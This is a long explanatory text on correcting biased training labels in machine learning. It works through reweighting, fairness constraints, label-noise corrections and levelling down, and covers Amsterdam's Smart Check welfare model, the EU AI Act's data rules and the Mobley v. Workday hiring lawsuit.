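|---|---|---|---|
| The data include too few members of a group | Collect more | The group's error is still falling as its data grow, and its labels are sound | The error stops falling while a gap remains |
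| One outcome is missing more often in a group | Reweight what remains | The developer knows roughly how much is missing, and the loss was random | The weighted success rate differs from the rate in a fresh sample |
| People mislabeled a group's examples | Relabel | Somebody can recognize the right answer | People with the same new label still differ by group on an outside measure |
| The label records the wrong quantity | Change the target | A closer measure exists and is equally accurate for each group | People with equal scores still have unequal needs |
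| Outcomes are missing or mislabeled, and nobody knows how many | Constrain the model | The groups have equal true base rates and are equally predictable | The gap narrows, but no group gets better results |
| The features predict less well for one group | Restrict the model's use | Staff have another way to decide the excluded cases | Staff use the model on those cases anyway |
| Nobody can check the labels or the model's errors | Don't build the model | The existing way of deciding is no worse | Reliable labels appear later and show that a model would do better |

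Some of these corrections have already come up, such as having people who know the dialect relabel posts, or predicting illness instead of costs in the hospital program. Rare outcomes have their own remedies, including moving the cut-off. Reweighting and constraints need more explanation because they are meant to recover the right rule from faulty data without new data.

### Counting the remaining successes three times

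The invented employer's data was missing two in three of group B's successes. That left 200 successes and 300 failures among the group's applicants with strong records, so the trained model rejected them. Counting each remaining success three times restores the complete data's totals of 600 successes and 300 failures for strong records, and 300 successes and 600 failures for weak ones.

The weight is 1/β, where β is the share of successes that remain. The training set doesn't contain β, so the developer has to find it another way. Blum and Stangl infer it from group A by assuming that both groups have the same true base rate. Group A has one success for every failure and group B's records have one for every three failures, so the weight is 3. But if only 40% of group B would really succeed, the right weight would be 2.

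An error like that may not change the decisions, because with any weight between 1.5 and 6, successes are the majority among group B's strong records and the minority among its weak ones. The predicted probabilities are more sensitive to the weight. With a weight of 5, group B's strong applicants would have a predicted chance of success of 77% instead of 67%, and an employer who ranked everyone together would put them all ahead of group A's strong applicants.

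Reweighting can also help when successes are mislabeled. If managers recorded 30% of group B's successes as failures, the data would have 630 labeled successes and 1,170 labeled failures. Giving each labeled success a weight of about 1.86 would make the totals equal. Group B's strong records would then have a weighted 780 successes to 480 failures, enough for the trained model to accept them. Their predicted chance of success, 62%, would still be too low because the mislabeled people would still count as failures.

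If both faults occur, they can hide each other. Suppose that 200 of 800 people would succeed and that the features identify them exactly. Two thirds of the 600 failures are missing from the data, and managers mislabel half of the successes. The data then contain 400 people, 100 of them labeled successes, so the recorded success rate matches the true rate of 25%. A developer who compares base rates will see nothing to correct. But the people who would succeed are evenly split between the two labels, and with slightly more mislabeling, a model trained on the data would reject them all. Blum and Stangl use these proportions to show that reweighting is not enough in general.

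### Requiring equal true positive rates

The correction in Blum and Stangl's main theorem doesn't require knowing how many outcomes are missing or mislabeled. The developer considers only rules with equal true positive rates in both groups and picks the one with the fewest errors, with rates and errors both measured on the faulty data. Under certain conditions, that rule is also the best one for the true outcomes.

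The next table applies this to the data with two in three of group B's successes missing.

| Rule | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | Mistakes in the faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong records in A, reject all of B | 67% | 0% | 2,700 |
| Accept strong records in both | 67% | 67% | 2,800 |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 3,900 |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 4,500 |

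Without a constraint, training selects the first rule. The constraint excludes it, because the model may reject all of group B only if it also rejects all of group A, which would cause 3,600 mistakes there. The best rule satisfies the constraint because the losses were random and removed the same share of successes from the strong and weak records. Of the 300 successes that remained, 200 had strong records, the same rate as in group A.

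The theorem assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly among the people it accepts and rejects. This makes the base rates equal. If no failures are missing, the remaining condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of group B's remaining successes that managers mislabel. With r at one fifth and η at one third, the condition holds however many successes are missing or mislabeled, as long as some remain. Group A is large enough to make rejecting everyone too costly. If group B were two thirds of the applicants, the condition would fail once fewer than a quarter of its successes remained, and the constrained model would reject everyone in both groups.

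Demographic parity would exclude the best rule here, because that rule accepts 42% of group B (500 of the 1,200 people in the data) and 50% of group A. Requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates would allow the best rule, but not if the successes were mislabeled. If 30% of them were, the rule would appear to have a false positive rate of 41% in group B and 33% in group A.

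Demographic parity works better when successes are mislabeled than when they are missing, because everyone is still in the data. The best rule still accepts 900 of the 1,800 people in group B, and among rules that accept the same share of each group, it makes the fewest errors against the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for mislabeling too, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which it recovers the best rule.

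### Where the guarantee ends

If the true base rates differ, the constraint can exclude the best rule even when the data are perfect. Suppose only 600 of group B's 1,800 applicants have strong records, with the same chances of success as before. Of the 800 who would succeed, 400 have strong records, so the best rule has a true positive rate of 50% in group B and 67% in group A. To close this gap, the model might accept a third of group B's applicants with weak records, most of whom would fail.

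Equal base rates do not guarantee equal true positive rates either. Suppose that half of group B has a strong record, and that 60% of these people and 40% of the others would succeed. Half of the group would succeed overall, as in group A, but the best rule's true positive rate for group B would be 60%, because the record predicts success less accurately there than in group A.

The losses also have to be random. If the best applicants had more offers elsewhere, the 300 successes left in the data might include only 100 with strong records. The best rule would then appear to find only a third of group B's successes, and the constraint would exclude it. An employer can't check any of these conditions from the faulty data alone.

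Sharma and Deshpande relax some of these assumptions by letting the best rule's error rate vary between types of applicant, as long as it stays below one half for each. They infer from equal base rates and equal acceptance that the best rule has equal true positive rates, but the example with 60% and 40% meets both conditions and still has a gap of seven points. A developer would need separate grounds to believe the true positive rates are equal.

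They also prove a version that holds for any pattern of errors, if the model can decline to decide uncertain cases. The guarantee covers only the cases that the best such model would decide. If that model decided only when the chance of success was at most 30% or at least 70%, it would decide none of the invented employer's cases, because every applicant's chance is one third or two thirds.

Another version covers any family of rules, but it requires that successes and failures go missing at similar rates and that the best rule remain the best when the probabilities change slightly. These extensions make the theorem more general, but using them still requires knowing something about how the data went wrong.

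Bias that recurs is harder to correct. If managers mislabeled 30% of those remaining at each of ten stages, only about 25 of group B's 900 successes would still have the right label, too few to measure a true positive rate reliably. Sharma and Deshpande show that repeated bias can eventually make recovery impossible.

### Correcting labels by calculation

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, search for suitable weights automatically. They train a model, measure how far it falls short of a chosen fairness standard, adjust the weights and train again. If the model favors a group too rarely, the group's positive examples get more weight and its negative ones less:

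weight of a positive example = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a negative example = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

The value of λ starts at zero and changes after each round. When λ is about 1.1, a positive example counts three times as much as a negative one, as in the correction for group B.

This method assumes that the true labels meet the fairness standard. If the standard is demographic parity, the developer assumes that the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes that whoever produced the labels stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed.

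Jiang and Nachum tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". The method classified 96.2% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training and 97.9% for training on the correct labels. However, they had given the method the true proportion of 2s, a tenth, and developers seldom have such a reliable figure for data about people.

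The results on five datasets about people are harder to interpret. On Adult, the method cut the violation of equal opportunity from 0.12 to 0.01 and raised the error rate only from 14.2% to 14.5%. On data about crime in US communities, the violation fell from 0.55 to 0.08, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 26.9%. The researchers measured both figures against the recorded labels, so some of the extra errors may be corrections of biased labels and others may be real mistakes.

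### When labels are wrong in both directions

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers successes recorded as failures, but raters can also record failures as successes. Suppose that in group B, 30% of successes are recorded as failures and 30% of failures as successes. Among 900 applicants with strong records, 510 are labeled successes, and among 900 with weak records, 390 are. The best rule now finds 510 of the 900 labeled successes, or 57%, compared with 67% in group A. Requiring equal true positive rates would therefore exclude this rule.

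Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove a more extreme result for two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has errors in both directions. In the second group, the measured true positive rate mixes the acceptance rates of people who would succeed and people who would fail. A model that treats the groups alike can equalize the measured rates only by accepting those who would fail as often as those who would succeed, which makes it useless.

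Their experiment on Adult came close to this. They reversed 30% of women's labels, left men's unchanged, and trained one model with the constraint and one without. The constraint lowered accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%, raised their false positive rate from 47% to 84%, and lowered accuracy for women from 91.6% to 88.3%.

If the developer knows the error rates, a calculation can undo the damage. Among n similar people in a group, let R be the number labeled successes, ε⁺ the share of real successes labeled failures, and ε⁻ the share of real failures labeled successes. Then

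real successes = (R − ε⁻n) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

For group B's strong records, this gives (510 − 270)/0.4 = 600, the correct number. Wang and colleagues build the same adjustment into the penalty for each mistake and similarly adjust the fairness constraint.

In another test on Adult, they reversed some labels for both sexes, at different rates. Uncorrected training produced a gap of 8.4 percentage points and an accuracy of 76.1%. With the true error rates, the correction reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy to 81.2%. With estimated rates, the gap was about as small, but accuracy did not improve. On the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people, the same correction increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points.

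The correction can also do harm when the original labels were right. If 900 strong applicants included 600 successes, all correctly labeled, applying the formula with 30% error rates would give 825 successes. When Wang and colleagues used estimated rates on Adult's original labels, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. They estimate the rates from labels that contradict a preliminary model's confident predictions. Such a model would learn a consistent prejudice, so the estimates could miss it.

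### Using a small trusted set

A developer can collect a small set of more reliable labels, for example by having specialists judge a random sample, instead of assuming what the true labels look like. A recent approach uses such a set to weight each example in the larger, less reliable training set.

In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train the model and choose the example weights together. Training rewards a good fit to both the weighted examples and the trusted set, so examples that are hard to reconcile with the trusted labels tend to lose weight. The method also learns a separate range of plausible models and weights for each group, and pulls these ranges toward a common center so that the larger group doesn't dominate.

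The researchers tested three versions on predicting a person's sex from photographs of faces. They added group-dependent label errors at two levels. The table gives one version's results at the higher level, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and groups compared | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with trusted set | Equal opportunity gap, ordinary training | Equal opportunity gap, with trusted set |
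|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW-A, heavy makeup or not | 82.1% | 85.9% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| FairFace, Black or white | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| UTKFace, by race | 77.0% | 78.7% | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The gap almost disappeared in one dataset but barely changed in the other two, so the results are weaker than the paper's claim of consistent improvement in both accuracy and fairness. The large gain also came from groups defined by makeup, which is closely related to the sex the model had to predict.

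The method depends on group membership not affecting the trusted labels. If specialists share the original raters' prejudice, the method will give more weight to examples whose labels reflect it. The developer should also keep some trusted labels out of training, because labels used to choose the weights can't provide an independent test.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the trusted set with predictions from CLIP, an existing image model, for 1% of the training pictures. On LFW-A the gap was 0.10, still smaller than with ordinary training. But this assumes that CLIP's predictions are fair, and a developer would need trusted labels to check that.

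*IFFair* (2025) estimates how removing each training example would change the model's errors on each group, then reweights the examples to reduce the disparity between groups. If a developer measures those errors on mislabeled data, the method could give more weight to the wrong examples.

### Equality by making people worse off

A correction can close a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" when it does not help the other group.

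Suppose a screening model finds 80% of lung cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. A developer who asks for equal true positive rates and the highest possible accuracy might get a model that finds 70% in both groups. For every 1,000 white patients with cancer, this model would miss 100 more than before. The developer could have achieved the same improvement for Black patients without this loss by lowering the cut-off only for them.

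The model does this because equality alone doesn't specify a level, so training settles on the most accurate one. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is uncertain, as it is for patients near their group's cut-off. Both groups have such patients, so changing a few uncertain decisions in each reduces accuracy less than changing many in one group, where some of the predictions would be fairly certain.

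Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the Adult and German credit datasets. In each case, the method narrowed the gap between groups by improving one group's results and worsening the other's. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) likewise reports that eight correction methods applied to tabular data lowered the privileged group's selection rate and true positive rate and raised the other group's.

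A correction that helps one group at another's expense isn't always faulty. An employer with 100 vacancies can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from another, and if the first group had been losing jobs to discrimination, that shift is the purpose of the correction. Cancer diagnosis is different, because finding one patient's tumor doesn't usually prevent doctors from finding another's. Limited scanning capacity could create a trade-off, but the developer should show that it exists.

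Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the screening model had to find at least 75% of cancers in each group, the developer would have to improve it for Black patients but would have no reason to make it worse for white patients. A gap of up to five points could remain, so this suits cases where the level of care matters more than strict equality. Developers should report each group's rate before and after any correction, because the gap would fall from 20 points to zero whether the model found 80% of cancers in both groups or none in either.

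### Gains that disappear on new data

In image recognition, a correction can make every group worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trace this to enforcing fairness on the training data. A large neural network can classify almost all its training pictures correctly, so the gap in errors between groups is close to zero on those pictures. A fairness constraint applied only to them has almost no gap to correct, even though the same network might classify 95% of one group's new pictures correctly and 85% of another's.

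Of the three parts of a group's error, noise and statistical bias are both near zero on such training data, so the gap on new pictures comes almost entirely from variance. Many of the methods the researchers tested still narrowed this gap, but they did so by lowering accuracy for all groups, and most for the group with the best results. A constant or random prediction satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, so any change that damages the model enough will look like an improvement in fairness.

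Smaller models are less prone to this problem because they can't fit every training example, so their training errors better predict their later errors. For large networks, the developer needs to measure fairness on data held back from training and check that accuracy has risen for the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues used held-back data to identify that group, then generated extra training pictures for it. Of the methods they tested, only this one improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group.

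Later evidence also favors adding varied examples. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that a combination of ways to alter and expand the training pictures consistently narrowed gaps without making the model less useful. It also reports that many correction methods do not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. A developer should therefore tune the ordinary model first, or gains from better settings may be mistaken for the effect of a correction.

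### Deleting the group from the data

Removing the column that records sex or race is the easiest correction, but it works only if the other features don't reveal the group. In the earlier hypothetical college example, the employer's model learned the managers' prejudice from where applicants had studied, even though its data didn't include their group. Jiang and Nachum describe ignoring the protected attribute as largely ineffective for this reason.

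If a separate model can predict the group from the remaining features, a model trained without the group column can still use that information, but the developer can no longer see it. Deleting the column also makes other corrections harder, because reweighting group B's successes or comparing true positive rates requires knowing who is in group B. It is often better to keep group membership in a separate file for training and testing, even if the finished model doesn't use it as a feature.

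### Restricting the model or not building it

If a sensor or a set of features works poorly for one group, the developer may be able to limit the model to cases where it has proved reliable. A clinic could use a skin-lesion model only for skin tones on which specialists have tested it, and send other patients to a dermatologist. The clinic then has to track what happens to the excluded patients, including how long they wait. Suppose the model handles 90% of patients with lighter skin and 40% of those with darker skin within a day, and the rest wait six weeks for an appointment. The restriction has then removed the unequal errors but made patients with darker skin more likely to face a long delay.

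If there are no better labels and nothing else to test the model against, nobody can tell whether a correction has helped. Not building the model keeps doubtful labels from affecting more people, but somebody still has to make the decisions. At St George's, abandoning the admissions program would have returned the first selection of applicants to the staff whose choices it had copied, and the school would still have had to change how they chose.

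## Consequences and legal duties once the model is in use

A correction that works on old cases can fail on new ones. This happened in Amsterdam, which spent years on a model to predict which welfare applications needed investigation, then abandoned it. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, several versions of the model and results for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review article, describes the officials' decisions.

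### What went into Amsterdam's model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this initial review. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people than the caseworkers and find more of the applications with errors. Smart Check scored each application using 15 features, such as the applicant's total assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postal codes.

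The training set came from 3,400 past investigations, so it had labels only for people someone had already chosen to investigate. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training examples had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. If the scores were accurate probabilities for an evenly split training set, and 7% of new applications needed investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. The model was therefore likely to flag too many people from every group.

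The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then reweighted the training data and, in 2023, ran the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications.

| Who was more likely to face a wrong flag | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, older applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
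|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch applicants |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| By parenthood | Not reported | Parents | Parents, by more than before | Parents |

### Why the first model flagged more migrants

The size and direction of the first model's bias depend on the measure. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, a relative difference of about 30%. Among applicants whose applications needed no investigation, the false positive rate was 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% for Dutch applicants, a relative difference of about 70%. But when the model flagged someone, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (39.6%) than about non-Dutch applicants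 (33.3%).

These figures also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had the positive label, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Investigators may have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, which would be label bias. Non-Dutch applicants may really have made more errors, perhaps because the forms were harder for them. Or the difference may come from whom the caseworkers chose to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, as the city's finding about the caseworkers' wrong flags suggests, they would more often find nothing. A model trained on the results would rate Dutch applicants as lower risk. This would be the bias reversal Rambachan and Roth describe.

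The published figures don't show which of these explanations is correct. To find out, the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of applications, ideally with investigators who didn't know the applicants' nationality.

### The correction and the pilot

The city gave more weight to positively labelled applicants with Western nationalities and less to negatively labelled ones. It did the opposite for applicants with non-Western nationalities. As in the clinic example, this weighting makes the groups' apparent base rates more similar, which helps only if the difference comes from faulty records.

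On the older applications, the reweighting almost removed the difference in wrong flags by nationality, but it widened the gap between parents and other people, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. When groups have different true rates, equality on all the measures at once is mathematically impossible, but a model with better features could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says that different true rates mathematically guarantee such trade-offs.

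In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city may have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones.

The difference could also be due to chance, since Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

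The two accounts also disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced them, while Pulitzer Center reports that a person also reviewed each application. Without a separate check of the applications the model cleared, nobody can tell how many errors it missed in each group. The journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test sets.

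In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing but acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

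A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Lower error rates would not have resolved that objection. The city went back to caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

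### From an error rate to a burden on people

An Amsterdam investigator can demand bank statements, summon an applicant to city hall or visit the person's home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. According to city figures that Pulitzer Center cites, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The number of extra people who go through this because of a gap between groups is

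extra wrongful investigations = people screened in the group × share with nothing to find × gap in false positive rates

The middle term matters because a false positive rate applies only to people whose investigation would find nothing. That was true of about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the first model's data, so the 18-point gap means 73 extra investigations per 1,000 applicants. Applying the gap to all 1,000 would give 180.

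The next table is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for Amsterdam.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications screened | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications with nothing to find (93%) | 7,440 | 1,860 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Wrongful investigations | 372 | 186 |
| Wrongful investigations at group A's rate | 372 | 93 |

The gap causes 93 extra investigations in group B. If each takes eight hours of the applicant's time and delays a weekly payment of €250 by three weeks, the group loses 744 hours and receives about €70,000 late. Levelling down, by raising group A's false positive rate to 10%, would close the gap but would cause 372 more wrongful investigations. A city should therefore report the number of people affected as well as the gap.

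In hiring, the corresponding calculation is the number of qualified applicants times the gap in true positive rates. If a model screens 5,000 qualified people over 40 and its true positive rate is four points lower for them than for younger people, 200 fewer of them get interviews than if the rates were equal. If one interview in ten leads to a job, 20 fewer of them are hired.

The harm can be greater if many employers use the same model. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If five employers made mistakes at this rate independently, only about one qualified applicant in 3,000 would be rejected by all five. If all five used the same model and it repeated its mistakes, one in five would be.

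### European rules on training data

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include models that employers use to screen applicants and that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a system like Smart Check would probably qualify. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, covers many of the checks in the earlier sections. Developers must record where the data came from, how people labeled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

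Article 10 also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the model's purpose. It sets no numerical threshold. A developer could argue that 3,400 past investigations represent the people a city investigates, while a regulator could reply that the model would score every applicant.

Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements more precise. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, authorities presume that developers who follow it meet the duties it covers. But the standards bodies fell behind schedule, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

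The postponement became law in July 2026 as part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and welfare, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the first date, nobody can enforce Article 10 against a hiring or welfare model, though the EU's existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

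The same amendment changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. Checking for bias requires data on group membership, but EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and similar characteristics. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 4a, which permits developers of high-risk systems to use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would be inadequate. The developer must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias.

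National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test, with robust safeguards.

Amsterdam's experience shows a difficulty with the deletion rule. The city appeared to have corrected the bias before the pilot, but new gaps emerged during it. A developer who had deleted the group data after the correction would have to collect them again to notice the new gaps. The ban on sharing the data also limits outside audits, though Amsterdam got around a similar problem by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them only totals.

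### Disparate impact in the United States

US employment law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. In cases about race or sex, the employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The defense is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

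Barocas and Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that this framework deals poorly with biased training data. An employer can defend a model by showing that it predicts job performance, but the model is trained to predict the recorded outcome. If supervisors underrated one group, a model that learned their prejudice will seem to predict performance well. It can look more accurate than a fairer model, as it did in the invented employer's data, and the employer could present that accuracy as evidence of business necessity.

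More accurate labels would weaken that defense. A model trained on them could serve as the less discriminatory alternative, much as a model that predicted illness did in the hospital program. But the employer usually holds the records a plaintiff would need to show this. Barocas and Selbst also warn that an employer who adjusts a model by race may face a claim of intentional discrimination.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area since 2025. That April, President Trump directed them by executive order to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier supported a lawsuit against the software company Workday, citing its own guidance on AI in hiring. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, that guidance was later deleted. The order did not repeal the underlying laws,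 so private plaintiffs can still sue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal cases but more from states and private plaintiffs.

### Mobley v. Workday

The Workday lawsuit is one of the first major tests of how these laws apply to AI hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday's platform. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin Gump, 2026) explains that Workday does not make the hires, but the court accepted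 that it could be liable as an "agent" to which employers had delegated part of the hiring process.

Mobley's complaint alleges that one Workday tool learned only from a company's current employees and would therefore favor people who resemble them. Such a training set would contain no outcomes for rejected applicants and might include few older workers. Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' workforces, and no court has decided the question. In June 2026, the judge also let a claim about proxy features proceed, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claim is that the software can screen out people with disabilities because of signs such as gaps in their employment history.

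On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim, reasoning that the same evidence could show whether the system harmed them as a group. The legal standard for provisional approval was low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's response of November 10. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that two companies built the three disputed features using different data. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not.

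That comparison is weak evidence either way, because most job applications are rejected. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million offers through Workday's platform in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. A useful test would compare rejection rates for similar older and younger applicants, with and without each feature. But Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyze age. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

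### What an outsider would need to see

Both cases show how much outside checks depend on the records a developer keeps. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a "datasheet" describing its origin and limits. The table lists what a datasheet should include and why it would matter for a model like Amsterdam's.

| What to document | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
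| The population the model will serve | To see that past investigations differ from new applications |
| How the cases entered the data | To find out who chose the people to investigate, and on what grounds |
| Who assigned the labels | To judge whether another investigator would have agreed |
| The exact definition of the label | To tell fraud from a paperwork mistake |
| Counts of each kind of error by group | To calculate several fairness measures and their margins of error |
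| Known gaps | To see which groups, such as migrant women, nobody has tested |

Counts are more useful than percentages because a reader can convert them into any of the measures above. They should cover the model before and after each correction, and the people it would replace.

Developers often leave such details out. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined 7,433 descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had descriptions that filled in every recommended section, compared with 8% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers bias and limitations, had the least content. The review of language technology papers found similar omissions in reporting on annotation.

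Public bodies don't always have bias test results to publish. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did publish an entry, *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry names three impact assessments and gives an end date of September 2023, but no start date.

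Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish annual audits for race and sex bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that investigators found these audits for only 18 of 391 employers. The others may not all have broken the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their software falls under it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit ignored the law or wasn't covered by it.

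There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the documents, but Amsterdam's records affected what people learned and did. After the council of benefit recipients gave feedback, the city used fewer features and excluded age. The journalists later found from the city's data that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, a comparison the city had not made.
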